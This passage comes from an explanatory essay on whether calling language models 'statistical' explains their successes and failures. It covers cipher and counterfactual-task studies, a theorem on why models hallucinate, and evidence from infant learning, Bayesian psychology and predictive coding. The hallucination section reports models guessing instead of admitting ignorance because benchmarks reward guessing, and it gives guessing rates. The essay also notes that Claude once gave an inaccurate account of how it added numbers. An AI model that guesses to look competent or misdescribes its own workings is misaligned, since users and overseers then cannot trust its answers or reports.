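GPT-4 decoded 51 per cent of whole sentences correctly when they came from news stories, but 13 per cent when they were jumbles of unlikely words. With a rarer cipher that shifts letters by ten places, its answers often had nothing to do with the message. It decoded one sentence about a doctor of humanities as "To be or not to be, that is the question". Bayes' rule accounts for this too. If a model can barely distinguish outputs that fit the input from those that don't, the most familiar text gets the highest probability.

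### Rare or just difficult?

Unusual tasks are often difficult as well, so McCoy and colleagues looked for pairs of tasks that differ in frequency but not in difficulty. Shifting letters back by two places is no harder than shifting them by one or three, but shifts of one and three are common in text, partly because Julius Caesar used a shift of three. GPT-4's accuracy was 82 per cent for a shift of one, 2 per cent for two and 76 per cent for three. A general method for shifting letters would not do so much worse on a shift of two.

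GPT-4 also sorted words into alphabetical order correctly 80 per cent of the time, but managed reverse alphabetical order only 32 per cent of the time. Web pages mention alphabetical order about 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order. The gap does not seem to arise because sorting backwards is harder, since GPT-4 sorted numbers almost equally well in ascending and descending order (82 and 80 per cent), which web pages mention about equally often. In counting tasks, accuracy was much higher for common numbers than for less common ones, even when the numbers differed by at most two.

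Some results fit the statistical description less neatly. A shift of 13 is by far the most common cipher online, but GPT-4 did better with shifts of one and three. It also decoded "This decision was influenced by the political climate of the time" as "This decryption was engineered by the programming language of the time". "Decryption" is a rarer word than "decision", so a preference for common words can't explain this error. The instructions were about ciphers, which apparently led GPT-4 to use words on that topic in its answer.

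These experiments are evidence against the view that GPT-4 shifted each letter by a rule that works for any shift and any text. They don't support the view that it looked up stored sentences either, since hardly any of the news sentences can have appeared in coded form in its training text, and it decoded half of them perfectly. GPT-4 might, for example, have shifted letters imperfectly and then corrected the result into likely words, or it might have recognised whole coded words. McCoy and colleagues say they do not claim that the models calculate the two terms in Bayes' rule. Their analysis is at Marr's computational level, and it predicts errors well without identifying the steps that produce them.

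### After training on reasoning

GPT-4 is now an old model. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, the first of what people now call reasoning models. OpenAI used rewards to train it to work through problems in a long chain of thought before answering, which changes which output counts as best. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests on o1 in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*.

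o1 was still more accurate when the answer was a likely sentence. On the rot-13 cipher, its accuracy rose from 47 per cent for the least likely sentences to 92 per cent for the most likely. It did almost as well on the least likely sentences as GPT-4 had done on news stories.

The effect of task rarity mostly disappeared with o1. GPT-4 had been right 3 per cent of the time when asked to form a word from the second letters of a list of words. o1 was right 99.9 per cent of the time, compared with 100 per cent for first letters. Scores this high leave little room for a difference to show, so McCoy and colleagues tried harder versions of two tasks. o1 again did better at alphabetical order than at reverse alphabetical order when all the words in a list began with the letter *i*. It also did better at shifting letters by 13 places than by 12 when the sentences were less likely.

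The model o1 also used far more chain-of-thought tokens for second-letter acronyms than for first-letter ones, although it got nearly all of both right. But for three of the five pairs of tasks, it used almost the same number for the common and rare versions.

McCoy and colleagues see these results as what one should expect from a model that OpenAI trained on reasoning and, in all likelihood, on predicting text as well. That seems right, but it is a weaker success than the one in 2023, because an account with two pressures and no measure of their relative strength predicts less than an account with one. If o1 had shown no trace of the old pattern, the same account could have explained that by saying the reasoning training had the stronger effect.

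### Familiar problems with a change

McCoy and colleagues describe a study by Wu and colleagues, also from 2023, that tested models on familiar tasks and on versions of those tasks with one assumption changed. For example, the programming language Python numbers the items in a list from 0, so item 1 of the list "apple, pear, plum" is "pear". Wu and colleagues asked models to work out what a program would do if Python numbered items from 1, so that item 1 would be "apple". The models reliably did worse on the altered tasks.

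A drop like this shows that the model's performance depends on more than the logic of the task, because the logic is hardly any harder. It doesn't show that the model was only reciting, since a model might apply the right method but sometimes revert to the usual assumption. McCoy and colleagues regard the result as a special case of sensitivity to frequency, and they found the same pattern in tasks that have no normal version. GPT-4 could sometimes multiply a number by 9/5 and add 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, but it never got the answer right when asked to multiply by 7/5 and add 31.

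Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026) found a similar weakness in newer models. In *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?*, they gave eight models two sets of probability problems. Average accuracy was 96 per cent on standard exercises and 59 per cent on problems with counterintuitive answers. The problems in the second set were chosen to mislead, so the comparison can't separate the effect of rarity from that of difficulty.

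In a more telling test, they rewrote well-known problems to remove the familiar wording but keep the same mathematics, and performance fell by over 20 per cent. We would expect this fall if models rely partly on recognising the wording, but couldn't predict it just from knowing that they calculate probabilities. Adding misleading hints to the questions reduced performance by up to 34 per cent. That result is less clearly due to frequencies in text, since training a model to please its users could also make it accept their suggestions.

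Avena and colleagues conclude that current models are not yet genuine probabilistic reasoners. Their results do show that the models' reasoning is unreliable in a way that depends on wording. But a model that could only recite solutions should have done much worse once the wording changed. The evidence therefore fits a model that partly recognises problems and partly works them out better than one that does only one or the other.

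### Why a model makes up birthdays

Language models also state plausible falsehoods, known as hallucinations. When the computer scientist Adam Kalai asked DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model, for his birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves that a model trained to match the probabilities of its training text will make such errors even if everything in that text is true.

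Suppose a source of text repeatedly picks one of ten people at random and correctly states that person's birthday. By chance, the training text covers only eight of them, and the model has learned those eight dates perfectly. For the other two, it has learned only that the birthday is one of 365 dates. If the model generates statements about all ten people equally often, and gives each of the 365 dates equal probability for those two, it will state a wrong birthday in 2/10 × 364/365 = 19.9 per cent of its statements.

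The model could avoid every error by never mentioning the two missing people. But if it gives a statement zero probability and that statement then appears, the pretraining penalty is infinite. Spreading the probability evenly over all the dates gives the true one 1/3,650, a penalty of only 11.8 bits, so training on prediction favours the model that makes things up.

The general result connects making errors to recognising them. Imagine a pile of statements, half of them drawn from the source and half chosen at random from all the possible errors. A simple test sorts the pile by calling a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above 1 divided by the number of possible errors. Kalai and colleagues proved that

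error rate ≥ 2 × (share of the pile sorted wrongly) − (number of valid statements / number of possible errors) − δ

Here δ is the difference between the total probabilities that the model and the source assign to the statements that pass the test. In the example there are 10 valid statements and 3,640 possible errors. The eight known birthdays pass the test. The true birthdays of the other two people fail because the model assigns each a probability of 1/3,650, slightly below the threshold of 1/3,640. These two make up a fifth of the valid half of the pile, so the test sorts a tenth of the pile wrongly. The model and the source both assign a total of 0.8 to the statements that pass, so δ is zero. The error rate must then be at least 2 × 0.1 − 10/3,640 = 19.7 per cent, just under the actual 19.9 per cent.

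The proof takes only a few steps:

1. Twice the share sorted wrongly equals the fraction of the source's statements that fail the test plus the fraction of possible errors that pass it.
2. Each error that passes has a probability above 1 divided by the number of errors. The fraction of errors that pass is therefore no larger than the total probability the model gives them.
3. The fraction of the source's statements that fail is at most δ more than the total probability the model gives to everything that fails. That total covers the errors that fail and the valid statements that fail. Each of these valid statements has a probability of at most 1 divided by the number of errors, so together they can't exceed the number of valid statements divided by the number of errors.
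4. Adding steps 2 and 3 gives the model's whole error rate, plus the two terms that the formula subtracts.

The bound depends only on the model's and the source's probabilities, not on tokens, layers or attention, so it holds for a transformer, an n-gram table or any other procedure that outputs such probabilities.

A second theorem in the paper covers arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, which a model can't work out from a pattern. If 20 per cent of the birthday facts in the training text appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20 per cent of birthday facts wrong. The theorem uses an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing. If a fifth of the birthdays in a large sample concern people who come up only once, about a fifth of the next ones will probably concern people who haven't come up at all. The bound holds for any algorithm that learns from the sample, up to small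 correction terms and the same δ.

This is a good example of a statistical description that explains something. The theorem predicts that models will make errors even after training on clean text, whereas the idea that models repeat mistakes from the web would predict none. It also predicts that the errors will concern facts found in a single obituary, but not Einstein's birthday. The explanation comes from the objective and the data, so it would be just as good if researchers found that the network stores birthdays in an unexpected way.

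The mathematics uses a minimal definition of truth. *Innovation* (2026) points out that in the framework Kalai and Santosh Vempala used for an earlier version of the result, a fact is anything the source of documents could produce. A model trained on Wikipedia would count as hallucinating if it stated something true that Wikipedia leaves out. The 2025 paper allows any division of statements into valid ones and errors, as long as the training text contains no errors.

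The theorem also doesn't make hallucination inevitable. A program that answers only from a database and a calculator, and otherwise says "I don't know", never hallucinates. It avoids errors because it doesn't match the probabilities of ordinary text, so its δ is large. Post-training can also move a model away from those probabilities, so Kalai and colleagues needed a separate explanation for why finished chatbots still hallucinate.

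### Tests that reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues' explanation is that developers optimise models for tests that reward guessing. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". A model with a 10 per cent chance of being right then gains 0.1 points on average by guessing and nothing by answering "I don't know", so guessing is always better. Nine of the ten popular tests that the researchers examined gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave only partial credit.

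"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold *t*. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If the chance of being right is *p*, answering earns *p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) points on average, which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. With a threshold of 0.9, the penalty is 9 points, so a model that is 80 per cent sure would lose a point on average by answering and should say that it doesn't know.

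Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that tests AI models, made a similar argument when it introduced AA-Omniscience, a test with 6,000 factual questions that counts wrong answers against a model. It also publishes a "hallucination rate": of the questions that a model fails to answer correctly, the share on which it guesses instead of declining. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) revised the questions, removing those that had become too easy or were publicly available. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) and Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) give these rates for the revised test:

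| Model | Developer | Share of unknown answers guessed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 50% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 50% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 55% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 59% |

All six language models output probabilities for the next token. If "statistical" means only that, they are all equally statistical, so the word can't explain why one guesses about fifteen times as often as another.

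A lack of knowledge doesn't explain the guessing either. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 10 percentage points more of the questions correctly than Gemini 4 Argon, but guessed more often on the rest. In Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, the lowest guessing rate on the earlier set of questions is 1 per cent, for MiniCPM5-1B, whose name suggests it has only about a billion weights. Rates also change quickly within one company. On those earlier questions, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured 92 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 51 per cent for the newer GPT-6 Astra, which was no less accurate.

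One would expect this pattern if guessing depends largely on post-training, as Kalai and colleagues argue, although the rates don't show what each company did differently. The exact figures also depend on the questions. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gave that model a rate of 15 per cent on the earlier set, not 4. The questions a model can't answer also differ from model to model, so the rates don't compare models on identical questions.

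The earlier results also show how much the grading matters. Gemini 4 Argon got 50 per cent of the questions right and GPT-6 Astra got 63 per cent, but when wrong answers counted against them, they scored 42 and 43 respectively.

### From "only prediction" to "cannot"

Some critics use the statistical description to predict that models will never be able to do certain things. Kempt and Lavie (2026), in *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*, report an argument of this kind that Felin and Holweg made in 2024. In outline, it goes as follows:

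1. A language model approximates reasoning statistically, from data.
2. People reason from theories about what causes what, so they can rule some things out as impossible. A model that has only data cannot.
3. Therefore, language models cannot achieve strict deduction.

Strict deduction means drawing conclusions that must be true if the premises are. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems, and had already helped to solve long-standing open problems. The open problems are stronger evidence of deduction than the test score, which might come from good guesses at the final answers. An open problem has no published solution to recall, and mathematicians accept a proof only if every step follows from what came before.

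If GPT-6 Astra is statistical in the sense of the first step, the conclusion doesn't follow, because a statistical system has contributed to strict deductions. The result doesn't refute the statistical description, since GPT-6 Astra still gives a probability to every possible next token, and a step in a proof can be the most probable continuation because it is correct. The result also doesn't show which procedure the model uses to find a proof, or whether it has anything like the theories about the world that Felin and Holweg think people have.

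A critic could reply that developers now train models on rewards for correct answers, so a model like GPT-6 Astra isn't "only prediction" any more. Kempt and Lavie similarly think that "stochastic parrot" was a fair description of models trained only to predict text but doesn't fit reasoning models. A critic who argues this way keeps the claim about older models but gives it up for current ones. The critic also concedes that outputting probabilities was never the obstacle, since reasoning models do that too.

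Another reply is that a model's proofs are not real deduction, however correct they are. On that definition, the claim that models don't deduce no longer predicts any failure, so it can't explain one either. There may still be good reasons for the definition, such as wanting deduction to require an understanding of the premises.

In 2023, McCoy and colleagues wrote that their claims had the form "X is harder than Y" for a language model, and never that a model can't do X. Someone who saw GPT-4 form only 3 per cent of second-letter acronyms correctly might have concluded that a next-token predictor can't do the task. A year later, o1 proved that conclusion wrong by doing the task almost perfectly, but it still used more tokens than for the common version, which is consistent with the task being harder.

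Counting letters is a similar case. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in all ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the same company, spelled out the word letter by letter and correctly counted one. Both models output next-token probabilities, so doing so could not have been what stopped DeepSeek-V3 from counting correctly.

A claim that a system can't do something can still be sound if it is based on specific information or steps the system lacks, as with the n-gram model that could name a murderer only by luck. Kalai and colleagues give an exact limit for a trigram model, which chooses each word using only the previous two. The model has to complete "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of", where the only correct answers are "her mind" and "his mind" respectively. Both prompts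 end in "out of", so the model must give "her" the same probability in both, and its average error rate can't be below one half. More training text wouldn't change this limit, which applies to any program that uses only the previous two words, including one that follows hand-written grammar rules.

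## Evidence from human minds and brains: whether the description fits them too

When GPT-4 decoded a message about "a bridge of their owl", it wrote "own", a far more likely word there. A person proofreading in a hurry could easily make the same mistake. If such errors show that GPT-4 is "just statistics", they seem to show the same about the proofreader. The parity argument makes the general claim that if a statistical description disqualifies language models from thinking or understanding, it disqualifies people too.

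### The parity argument

The blogger Scott Alexander gives a detailed version of the argument in Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (2026). Alexander thinks that people who call a model "just a next-token predictor" are confusing several levels, each of which has a counterpart in people:

| Level | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| What designed the system | Evolution, which selects for survival and reproduction | Companies, which want to make a profit |
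| How it learns | It predicts the next sensation and corrects its errors | It predicts the next token and corrects its errors |
| Its thoughts | Knowledge of the world and ordinary steps, such as carrying the one | Probably much the same |
| What lies underneath | Neurons whose activity forms strange geometric shapes | Artificial units whose activity forms strange geometric shapes |

These are not Marr's levels. The top two rows describe what shaped a system, and the bottom two describe how it works now. The argument then runs roughly as follows:

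1. A language model is a next-token predictor in the sense that training shaped it to predict tokens.
2. People are predictors in the same sense, because the brain learns by predicting what it will sense next.
3. Predicting tokens does not describe the steps of a model's reasoning, just as predicting sensations does not describe the steps of a person's.
4. So there is no level at which models are predictors and people are not.
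5. People think and understand.
6. Therefore, being a predictor does not rule out thinking or understanding.

Premise 2 relies on predictive coding, a theory of the brain, and Alexander says that the brain's way of learning is very similar to a model's training but not identical. But the argument doesn't depend entirely on that theory. Evolution selected people's ancestors for survival and reproduction, yet people doing arithmetic aren't thinking about reproduction. A monk can swear an oath of celibacy with a brain that evolution shaped for having children. So a process with a narrow objective can produce a system with abilities outside that objective, whether or not brains learn by prediction.

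That is a good answer to critics who reason from the training objective alone. Critics who are making a claim about the internal procedure would dispute premise 3, which needs evidence from inside the system. For language models, Alexander cites the study of how Claude predicts line breaks. For people, he relies mainly on the fact that doing mathematics doesn't feel like predicting anything. This is weak evidence about mechanism, because descriptions of one's own thinking can be wrong. When researchers asked Claude how it had added two numbers, it described the method taught in school, although it had used a different one.

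Alexander suggests, in an admitted oversimplification, that children learn to add partly because only addition correctly predicts what a teacher will say after "three plus three is". But a child who had memorised the answers would predict the teacher's words just as well, so good predictions don't show how a child or a network arrives at its answers.

### Infants who find words in a stream of syllables

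One of the best-known experiments on human learning shows that babies pick up statistics very early. In *Statistical learning by 8-month-old infants*, Saffran, Aslin and Newport (1996) asked how babies find the words in speech, since pauses don't reliably mark word boundaries. They played babies two minutes of synthesised speech made up of four invented three-syllable words in random order. The speech was a monotone without pauses, such as "bidakupadotigolabubidaku".

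The only clue to where a word ended was the transitional probability, or how often one syllable leads to another. An n-gram model with one token of context calculates its probabilities by dividing counts in the same way. Within a word the probability was 1, because "da" always followed "bi". Between words it was about 0.33, because any of the other three words could come next.

The babies then heard short test sequences, each repeated for as long as they looked towards a blinking light. Some were words from the stream, and others were "part-words", made from the last syllable of one word and the first two of another. The babies listened to the part-words for 7.60 seconds on average and to the words for 6.77 seconds. Babies in such experiments often attend longer to what is new, so the difference suggests that they had learned which syllables belonged together.

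The infants' preference doesn't show that they had calculated transitional probabilities. The stream contained 180 words, so each of the four words occurred about 45 times and each part-word about 15 times. An infant who remembered the most frequent three-syllable sequences would have shown the same preference. *Structured Sequence Learning* describes a later experiment that controlled for how often the syllables occurred together, and infants could still use the lower transitional probabilities between words.

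Even so, psychologists disagree about the procedure infants use. As *Five Ways in Which Computational Modeling Can Help Advance Cognitive Science* explains, one view is that infants track the probabilities and place a boundary where they are lowest. Another is that infants remember pairs of syllables they have heard often, treat each pair as a chunk, and build larger chunks from smaller ones. Franco and Destrebecqz (2012), in *Chunking or not chunking?*, point out that the two accounts are hard to tell apart because they make similar predictions in similar experiments.

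Some evidence supports chunking. According to *Statistical Learning Across Development*, infants end up with whole word-like units, which a mechanism that only tracks probabilities cannot fully explain. *Cognitive mechanisms of statistical learning and segmentation of continuous sensory input* reports one reviewer's conclusion that transitional probabilities are neither sufficient nor necessary for finding words, but considers it possible that infants use both chunking and transitional probabilities. So "statistical learning" is a good description of what the infants achieved, and researchers are still working out how they did it.

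Nobody infers from this experiment that the babies will never understand language. But finding where words begin and end is only a small part of learning a language, and babies also see what the people around them are talking about. Rodents and dogs are capable of statistical learning too, as *Sleeping neonates track transitional probabilities in speech* notes, so it isn't enough for language alone.

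### Bayesian models of the mind

Psychologists also describe adult thinking in statistical terms. A Bayesian model of a task assigns each possible answer a prior probability and multiplies it by how well the answer fits the evidence. Psychologists then compare the highest-scoring answers with the ones people give. McCoy and colleagues used the same kind of calculation to predict that GPT-4 would write "own" for "owl". Ku and colleagues say that Bayesian models have been instrumental in explaining perception, language, categorization and judgments about how physical objects will behave. They place these models at Marr's computational level.

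A decade before ChatGPT, psychologists argued about whether a model of this kind that fits people's answers reveals anything about what goes on in their heads. In *Bayesian Fundamentalism or Enlightenment?* (2011), Jones and Love objected that much of the Bayesian research tried to explain behaviour from rational principles alone, without any psychological or neural processes. They compared it to behaviourism, which set aside what happens in the mind and studied only behaviour. Their *Pinning down the theoretical commitments of Bayesian cognitive models* (2011) calls this approach "Bayesian Fundamentalism" and recommends a "Bayesian Enlightenment" that studies rational principles and mechanisms together.

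Bowers and Davis thought that Bayesian models of the mind were often not even good descriptions (*Bayesian just-so stories in cognitive psychology and neuroscience*, 2012). They argued that a researcher can choose the prior probabilities and the measure of fit after seeing the data, which makes the models impossible to refute.

The "owl" example shows how this could happen. The calculation favoured "own" because its prior probability was 0.3. If someone answered "owl" instead, a researcher could lower the prior probability of "own" to 0.003, and the calculation would then favour "owl" by 3 to 1. The model would now fit, but a researcher could make it fit any answer this way. To make a real prediction, a researcher has to get the prior probabilities from a source other than the answers, as McCoy and colleagues did when they chose words that were likely or unlikely in ordinary text.

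Griffiths, Chater and colleagues (2012), in *How the Bayesians Got Their Beliefs (and What Those Beliefs Actually Are)*, replied that Bowers and Davis had misdescribed the field and had not tested the Bayesian approach against specific alternatives. In *Is That What Bayesians Believe?* (2012), Bowers and Davis took the reply to mean that few researchers, if any, think the brain actually performs Bayesian calculations, and that the models are tools for explaining why people behave as they do, given the problems they face.

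Alison Gopnik, who studies how children learn, goes further in *Probabilistic models as theories of children's minds*, writing that Bayesian inference is one mechanism by which children learn about causes. That is a claim about the procedure, so it needs evidence about the steps children take as well as the answers they reach. *Don't throw out the Bayes with the bathwater* (2011) defends the computational-level models, arguing that they do not reject mechanism and should meet the same empirical standards as any others.

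Both sides of this dispute distinguish the claim that people's answers fit a statistical model from the claim that people calculate statistics. It would be odd not to make the same distinction for language models. Bowers and Davis' complaint also applies to anyone who explains both a chatbot's successes and its failures as "statistics".

### Errors that people and models share

People's judgments of probability are often incoherent, and so are GPT-4's. For any two events A and B, the rules of probability require that

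P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) = 0

Suppose someone thinks there is a 60 per cent chance of rain tomorrow, a 50 per cent chance of wind, a 40 per cent chance of both and a 90 per cent chance of at least one. The first two probabilities minus the last two should equal zero, but 0.6 + 0.5 − 0.4 − 0.9 = −0.2, so the four judgments can't all be right. Ku and colleagues report that sums like this, calculated from people's and GPT-4's answers, depart from zero systematically and in similar ways.

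People and GPT-4 also vary in similar ways when asked repeatedly about the same event. Their answers vary most for events to which they give middling probabilities and least for events they consider nearly certain or nearly impossible. Recalling a few similar cases and reporting the proportion in which the event happened would produce this pattern. If each answer draws on ten recalled cases, the answers will have a standard deviation of 0.16 for an event that happens half the time and 0.07 for one that happens 95 per cent of the time.

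But many other processes would produce the same shape, because a probability has to lie between 0 and 1. If the average answer is 0.95, most answers must be close to it, since none can be above 1. In general, when the average is *m*, the variance can't exceed *m*(1 − *m*), which is largest when *m* is one half. So this similarity is only weak evidence that people and GPT-4 arrive at their answers in the same way.

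A third shared error concerns logic. Ku and colleagues note that people are more likely to judge an argument valid when they agree with its conclusion, and that language models have the same bias. For example, many people accept the argument "All flowers need water; roses need water; therefore roses are flowers." Its conclusion is true, but the argument is invalid because things that aren't flowers, such as grass, need water too.

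These results make it hard to argue from incoherent probabilities that language models don't reason, since the same argument would show that people don't reason either. The results are much weaker evidence that people and language models make these mistakes for the same reason. A language model learns from text written by people, so it could have picked up their mistakes without sharing the process behind them.

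People and language models don't always make the same errors. When choosing between gambles, models that write out their reasoning almost always pick the option with the highest expected value, while people often don't. These models also predict that people will choose more rationally than they do.

### Predictive coding and the brain

The parity argument's second premise is about how brains learn. According to predictive coding, the brain constantly predicts its input and compares each prediction with what arrives. It then uses the difference, called prediction error, to correct the prediction and, over time, improve its model of the world. Researchers first developed the theory to explain vision and later extended it to language. The idea that people anticipate words is fairly uncontroversial, but *Prediction during language comprehension* (Ryskin and Nieuwland, 2023) says that little is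 known about the mechanisms.

If the theory of predictive coding is right, the brain compares its predictions with its input as part of perceiving. For a language model, only the training program makes that comparison, so it stops when training ends. "Predictor" would then describe the human mechanism better than the model's, which is a problem for anyone who argues that models don't think because they are predictors.

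The most influential evidence for word prediction in the brain comes from Goldstein, Zada and colleagues (2022), in *Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models*. They first had 50 people guess each of the 5,113 words in the transcript of a 30-minute podcast, given the ten words before it. On average, 28 per cent of the guesses were right, compared with 6 per cent for always guessing "the". Words that more people guessed correctly also tended to get higher probabilities from GPT-2 (a correlation of 0.79, where 1 would be perfect). When GPT-2 could use only two words of context, the correlation fell to 0.46.

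They then turned to nine people with epilepsy, who had a total of 1,339 electrodes recording their brain activity. These patients simply listened to the podcast. To find out whether their brains anticipated the words, the researchers did the following:

1. They represented each word by a list of numbers that reflects the company the word keeps in text.
2. For each electrode, they fitted a regression that estimates brain activity from those numbers. They did this separately for many moments before and after each word began.
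3. They tested the regression on words that they had not used to fit it.

The regression did better than chance up to 800 milliseconds before a word began, so the activity contained information about a word the listener had not yet heard. When GPT-2 predicted the wrong word, the activity beforehand reflected the predicted word, while the activity afterwards reflected the word the speaker said. About 400 milliseconds after a word began, activity was higher for words to which GPT-2 had given a low probability.

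Goldstein and colleagues conclude that brains and language models share three principles: both predict the next word, measure surprise when it arrives, and represent each word according to its context. The researchers say that the internal mechanisms differ, so the similarity they claim is in what the two systems compute. Whether GPT-2 itself computes surprise is debatable, because the researchers calculated it from the model's outputs.

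### Who is doing the predicting?

Schönmann, Szewczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Stimulus dependencies—rather than next-word prediction—can explain pre-onset brain encoding*, found a problem with this method. Neighbouring words carry information about each other. If a word is "Holmes", the one before it was quite likely "Sherlock". A regression given the next word, "Holmes", can therefore estimate the brain's response to "Sherlock", even if the brain isn't anticipating anything.

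To test this explanation, they analysed recordings of three people who had each listened to ten hours of Sherlock Holmes stories. They found the same two signs of prediction as the earlier study, namely that the regression worked before a word began and worked better for predictable words. They then replaced the brain recordings with measurements of the sound, such as its loudness in eight frequency bands. Both signs appeared again, even though a sound recording can't predict anything. They also appeared with the podcast from the earlier study.

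Goldstein and colleagues had tried to rule out this kind of explanation, for example by removing pairs of words that occurred more than once. Schönmann and colleagues applied the same correction to the sound measurements, and the apparent prediction remained. In a second set of recordings, in which 27 people listened to computer-generated speech, neither the brain activity nor the sound showed the advantage for predictable words.

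The same problem may affect the result for GPT-2's wrong guesses, though that result looks harder to explain away. GPT-2 bases a wrong guess on the preceding words, so the guess also carries information about those words, which the listener has just heard.

None of this shows that brains don't predict, and Schönmann and colleagues cite other evidence that they do, such as the effect of predictability on reading times. Antonello (2026), in *Does the brain really know what word is coming next?*, argues more generally that these methods find correlations, and that claims about causes need other kinds of experiments. Researchers who study language models can replace part of a network's activity and see whether its predictions change, but neuroscientists can rarely intervene so precisely in a person's brain.

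### Why language models match brain activity

Researchers can also use language models to estimate people's brain activity after they hear a word, and the models that predict words best tend to give the best estimates. Some researchers took this as a sign that the brain's own objective is to predict words. Antonello and Huth (2024) tested this inference in *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?*, using brain scans of five people who each listened to about five hours of podcast stories. They took 97 numerical representations of the stories from language models, translation programs and other software, and measured how well each could be used to estimate the brain activity.

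They found the expected correlation with predicting the next word. But other properties of the representations did about as well:

| Property of a representation | Correlation with how well it matched brain activity |
|---|---|
| How well it predicts the next word | 0.847 |
| How useful it is for reconstructing the other representations | 0.864 |
| How useful it is for reconstructing part of an English-to-German translation program | 0.780 |

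If the first correlation showed that the brain's objective is to predict words, the third would suggest that its objective is to translate English into German, yet none of the five listeners spoke fluent German. Antonello and Huth think it more likely that all three correlations have a common cause. A representation that captures many features of language will be useful for prediction, translation and estimating brain activity.

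They also compared how well each layer of GPT-2 matched brain activity. The last layers are the best at predicting the next word, so if the brain represents next-word predictions, some part of it should match those layers. In the smaller, twelve-layer version of GPT-2, the ninth layer matched brain activity best. The twelfth explained no additional activity in any part of the brain.

One possible reply is that the brain predicts something more abstract than the next word. Antonello and Huth find this plausible, but they ask its supporters to say what observation would count against it. They take their results as a reason to stop counting the match between language models and the brain as evidence for predictive coding, but not as evidence against it.

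Caucheteux, Gramfort and King (2023), in *Evidence of a predictive coding hierarchy in the human brain*, analysed scans of 304 people and argue that the brain predicts over several timescales at once, whereas language models learn to predict nearby words. *fMRI reveals language-specific predictive coding during naturalistic sentence comprehension* reports that the brain's predictions depend both on which words tend to occur together and on hierarchical sentence structure. If so, human prediction uses more than word associations. Because a system can use sentence structure to predict words, finding prediction in a brain or a model doesn't mean that it has only associations.

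The more recent *Temporal structure of natural language processing in the human brain* comes closer to comparing procedures. It finds that the order in which brain responses to a word unfold corresponds to the order of a language model's layers. This is some evidence that the two process language in similar stages. But the same correspondence might appear if both started with individual words and gradually took in more context, even by different means, so it doesn't show what happens at each stage.

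### Surprise and reading times

People take longer to read unexpected words. According to surprisal theory, this is because the effort of processing a word is proportional to its surprisal, the logarithm of 1/*p*, which is also the pretraining penalty. Psychologists therefore often use language models to estimate how hard people will find each word.

The theory risks becoming empty if researchers may choose any probabilities they like. *Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)* (2026) shows that one can always construct probabilities that fit. Suppose only two words can come next, and readers find one easy (1 unit of difficulty) and the other hard (3 units). If we give each word a probability proportional to 2 to the power of minus its difficulty, the easy word gets 0.8 and the hard word 0.2, with surprisals of 0.32 and 2.32 bits. Adding 0.68 to both gives the original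 difficulties, 1 and 3. If readers had found the other word easier, the same method would have given it 0.8.

Researchers usually take the probabilities from a model trained on text, so the theory can fail, and sometimes it does. In *Across the Levels of Analysis*, Nair and Phillips (2026) accept that probabilities estimate average difficulty well. But they list cases where the probabilities from language models don't capture how people process sentences, such as when a sentence reverses who did what to whom, as in "the man bit the dog". They also argue that these probabilities mix up whether a word is related to the words before it with whether it is expected in that place.

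Nair and Phillips see a precedent in the 1960s, when psychologists tried to explain a sentence's difficulty by the number of grammatical transformations it involved. That theory, now mainly a cautionary tale, also related overall difficulty to an overall measure of complexity. Nair and Phillips want models of the mental steps themselves, and mention recent predictive coding models that estimate reading times about as well as language models of similar size.

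Very similar word probabilities can also come from networks that work differently inside. *surprisal is Not a Theory* (Buxó-Lugo, De Santo and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-2 with two other small models, Pythia and RoBERTa, on 3,085 sentences that people had completed. GPT-2's and Pythia's final probabilities were very similar (a correlation of 0.92), and each correlated moderately with how often people chose a word. The researchers then read out each layer as if it were the last and checked how many of its ten most probable tokens were real words. In Pythia, the early layers produced mostly fragments of computer code, and real words appeared gradually. GPT-2 produced real words in almost every layer. In RoBERTa, real words appeared in the first layers, disappeared in the middle ones and returned at the end.

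Some of this difference may come from the method. Pythia represents input and output tokens differently, so its early layers could contain the right information in a form that this method misses. Still, the three models don't all reach their probabilities in the same way, so they can't all work like people internally. Matching people's guesses is therefore not enough to show that a model works as people do.

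Buxó-Lugo and colleagues also describe an error in a dataset of reading times that more than 120 papers cite. The original release paired the times with the wrong words, one place off, and surprisal seemed to explain them anyway. Difficulty with one word often slows readers down on the next, which may account for part of this success. But the success of a theory about the effort of processing a particular word should have depended more on which word people were reading.

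### Replies to the parity argument

A critic can accept that brains predict and still deny that prediction is their function. Hearts make a thumping noise, but their function is to pump blood. Likewise, brains keep people alive, and prediction may be only one of the ways they do it. The "dark room problem" is a common objection to treating prediction as the brain's sole aim. Someone who wanted only to avoid prediction errors could sit in a dark, silent room, where nothing unexpected happens, but most people would soon get bored and leave.

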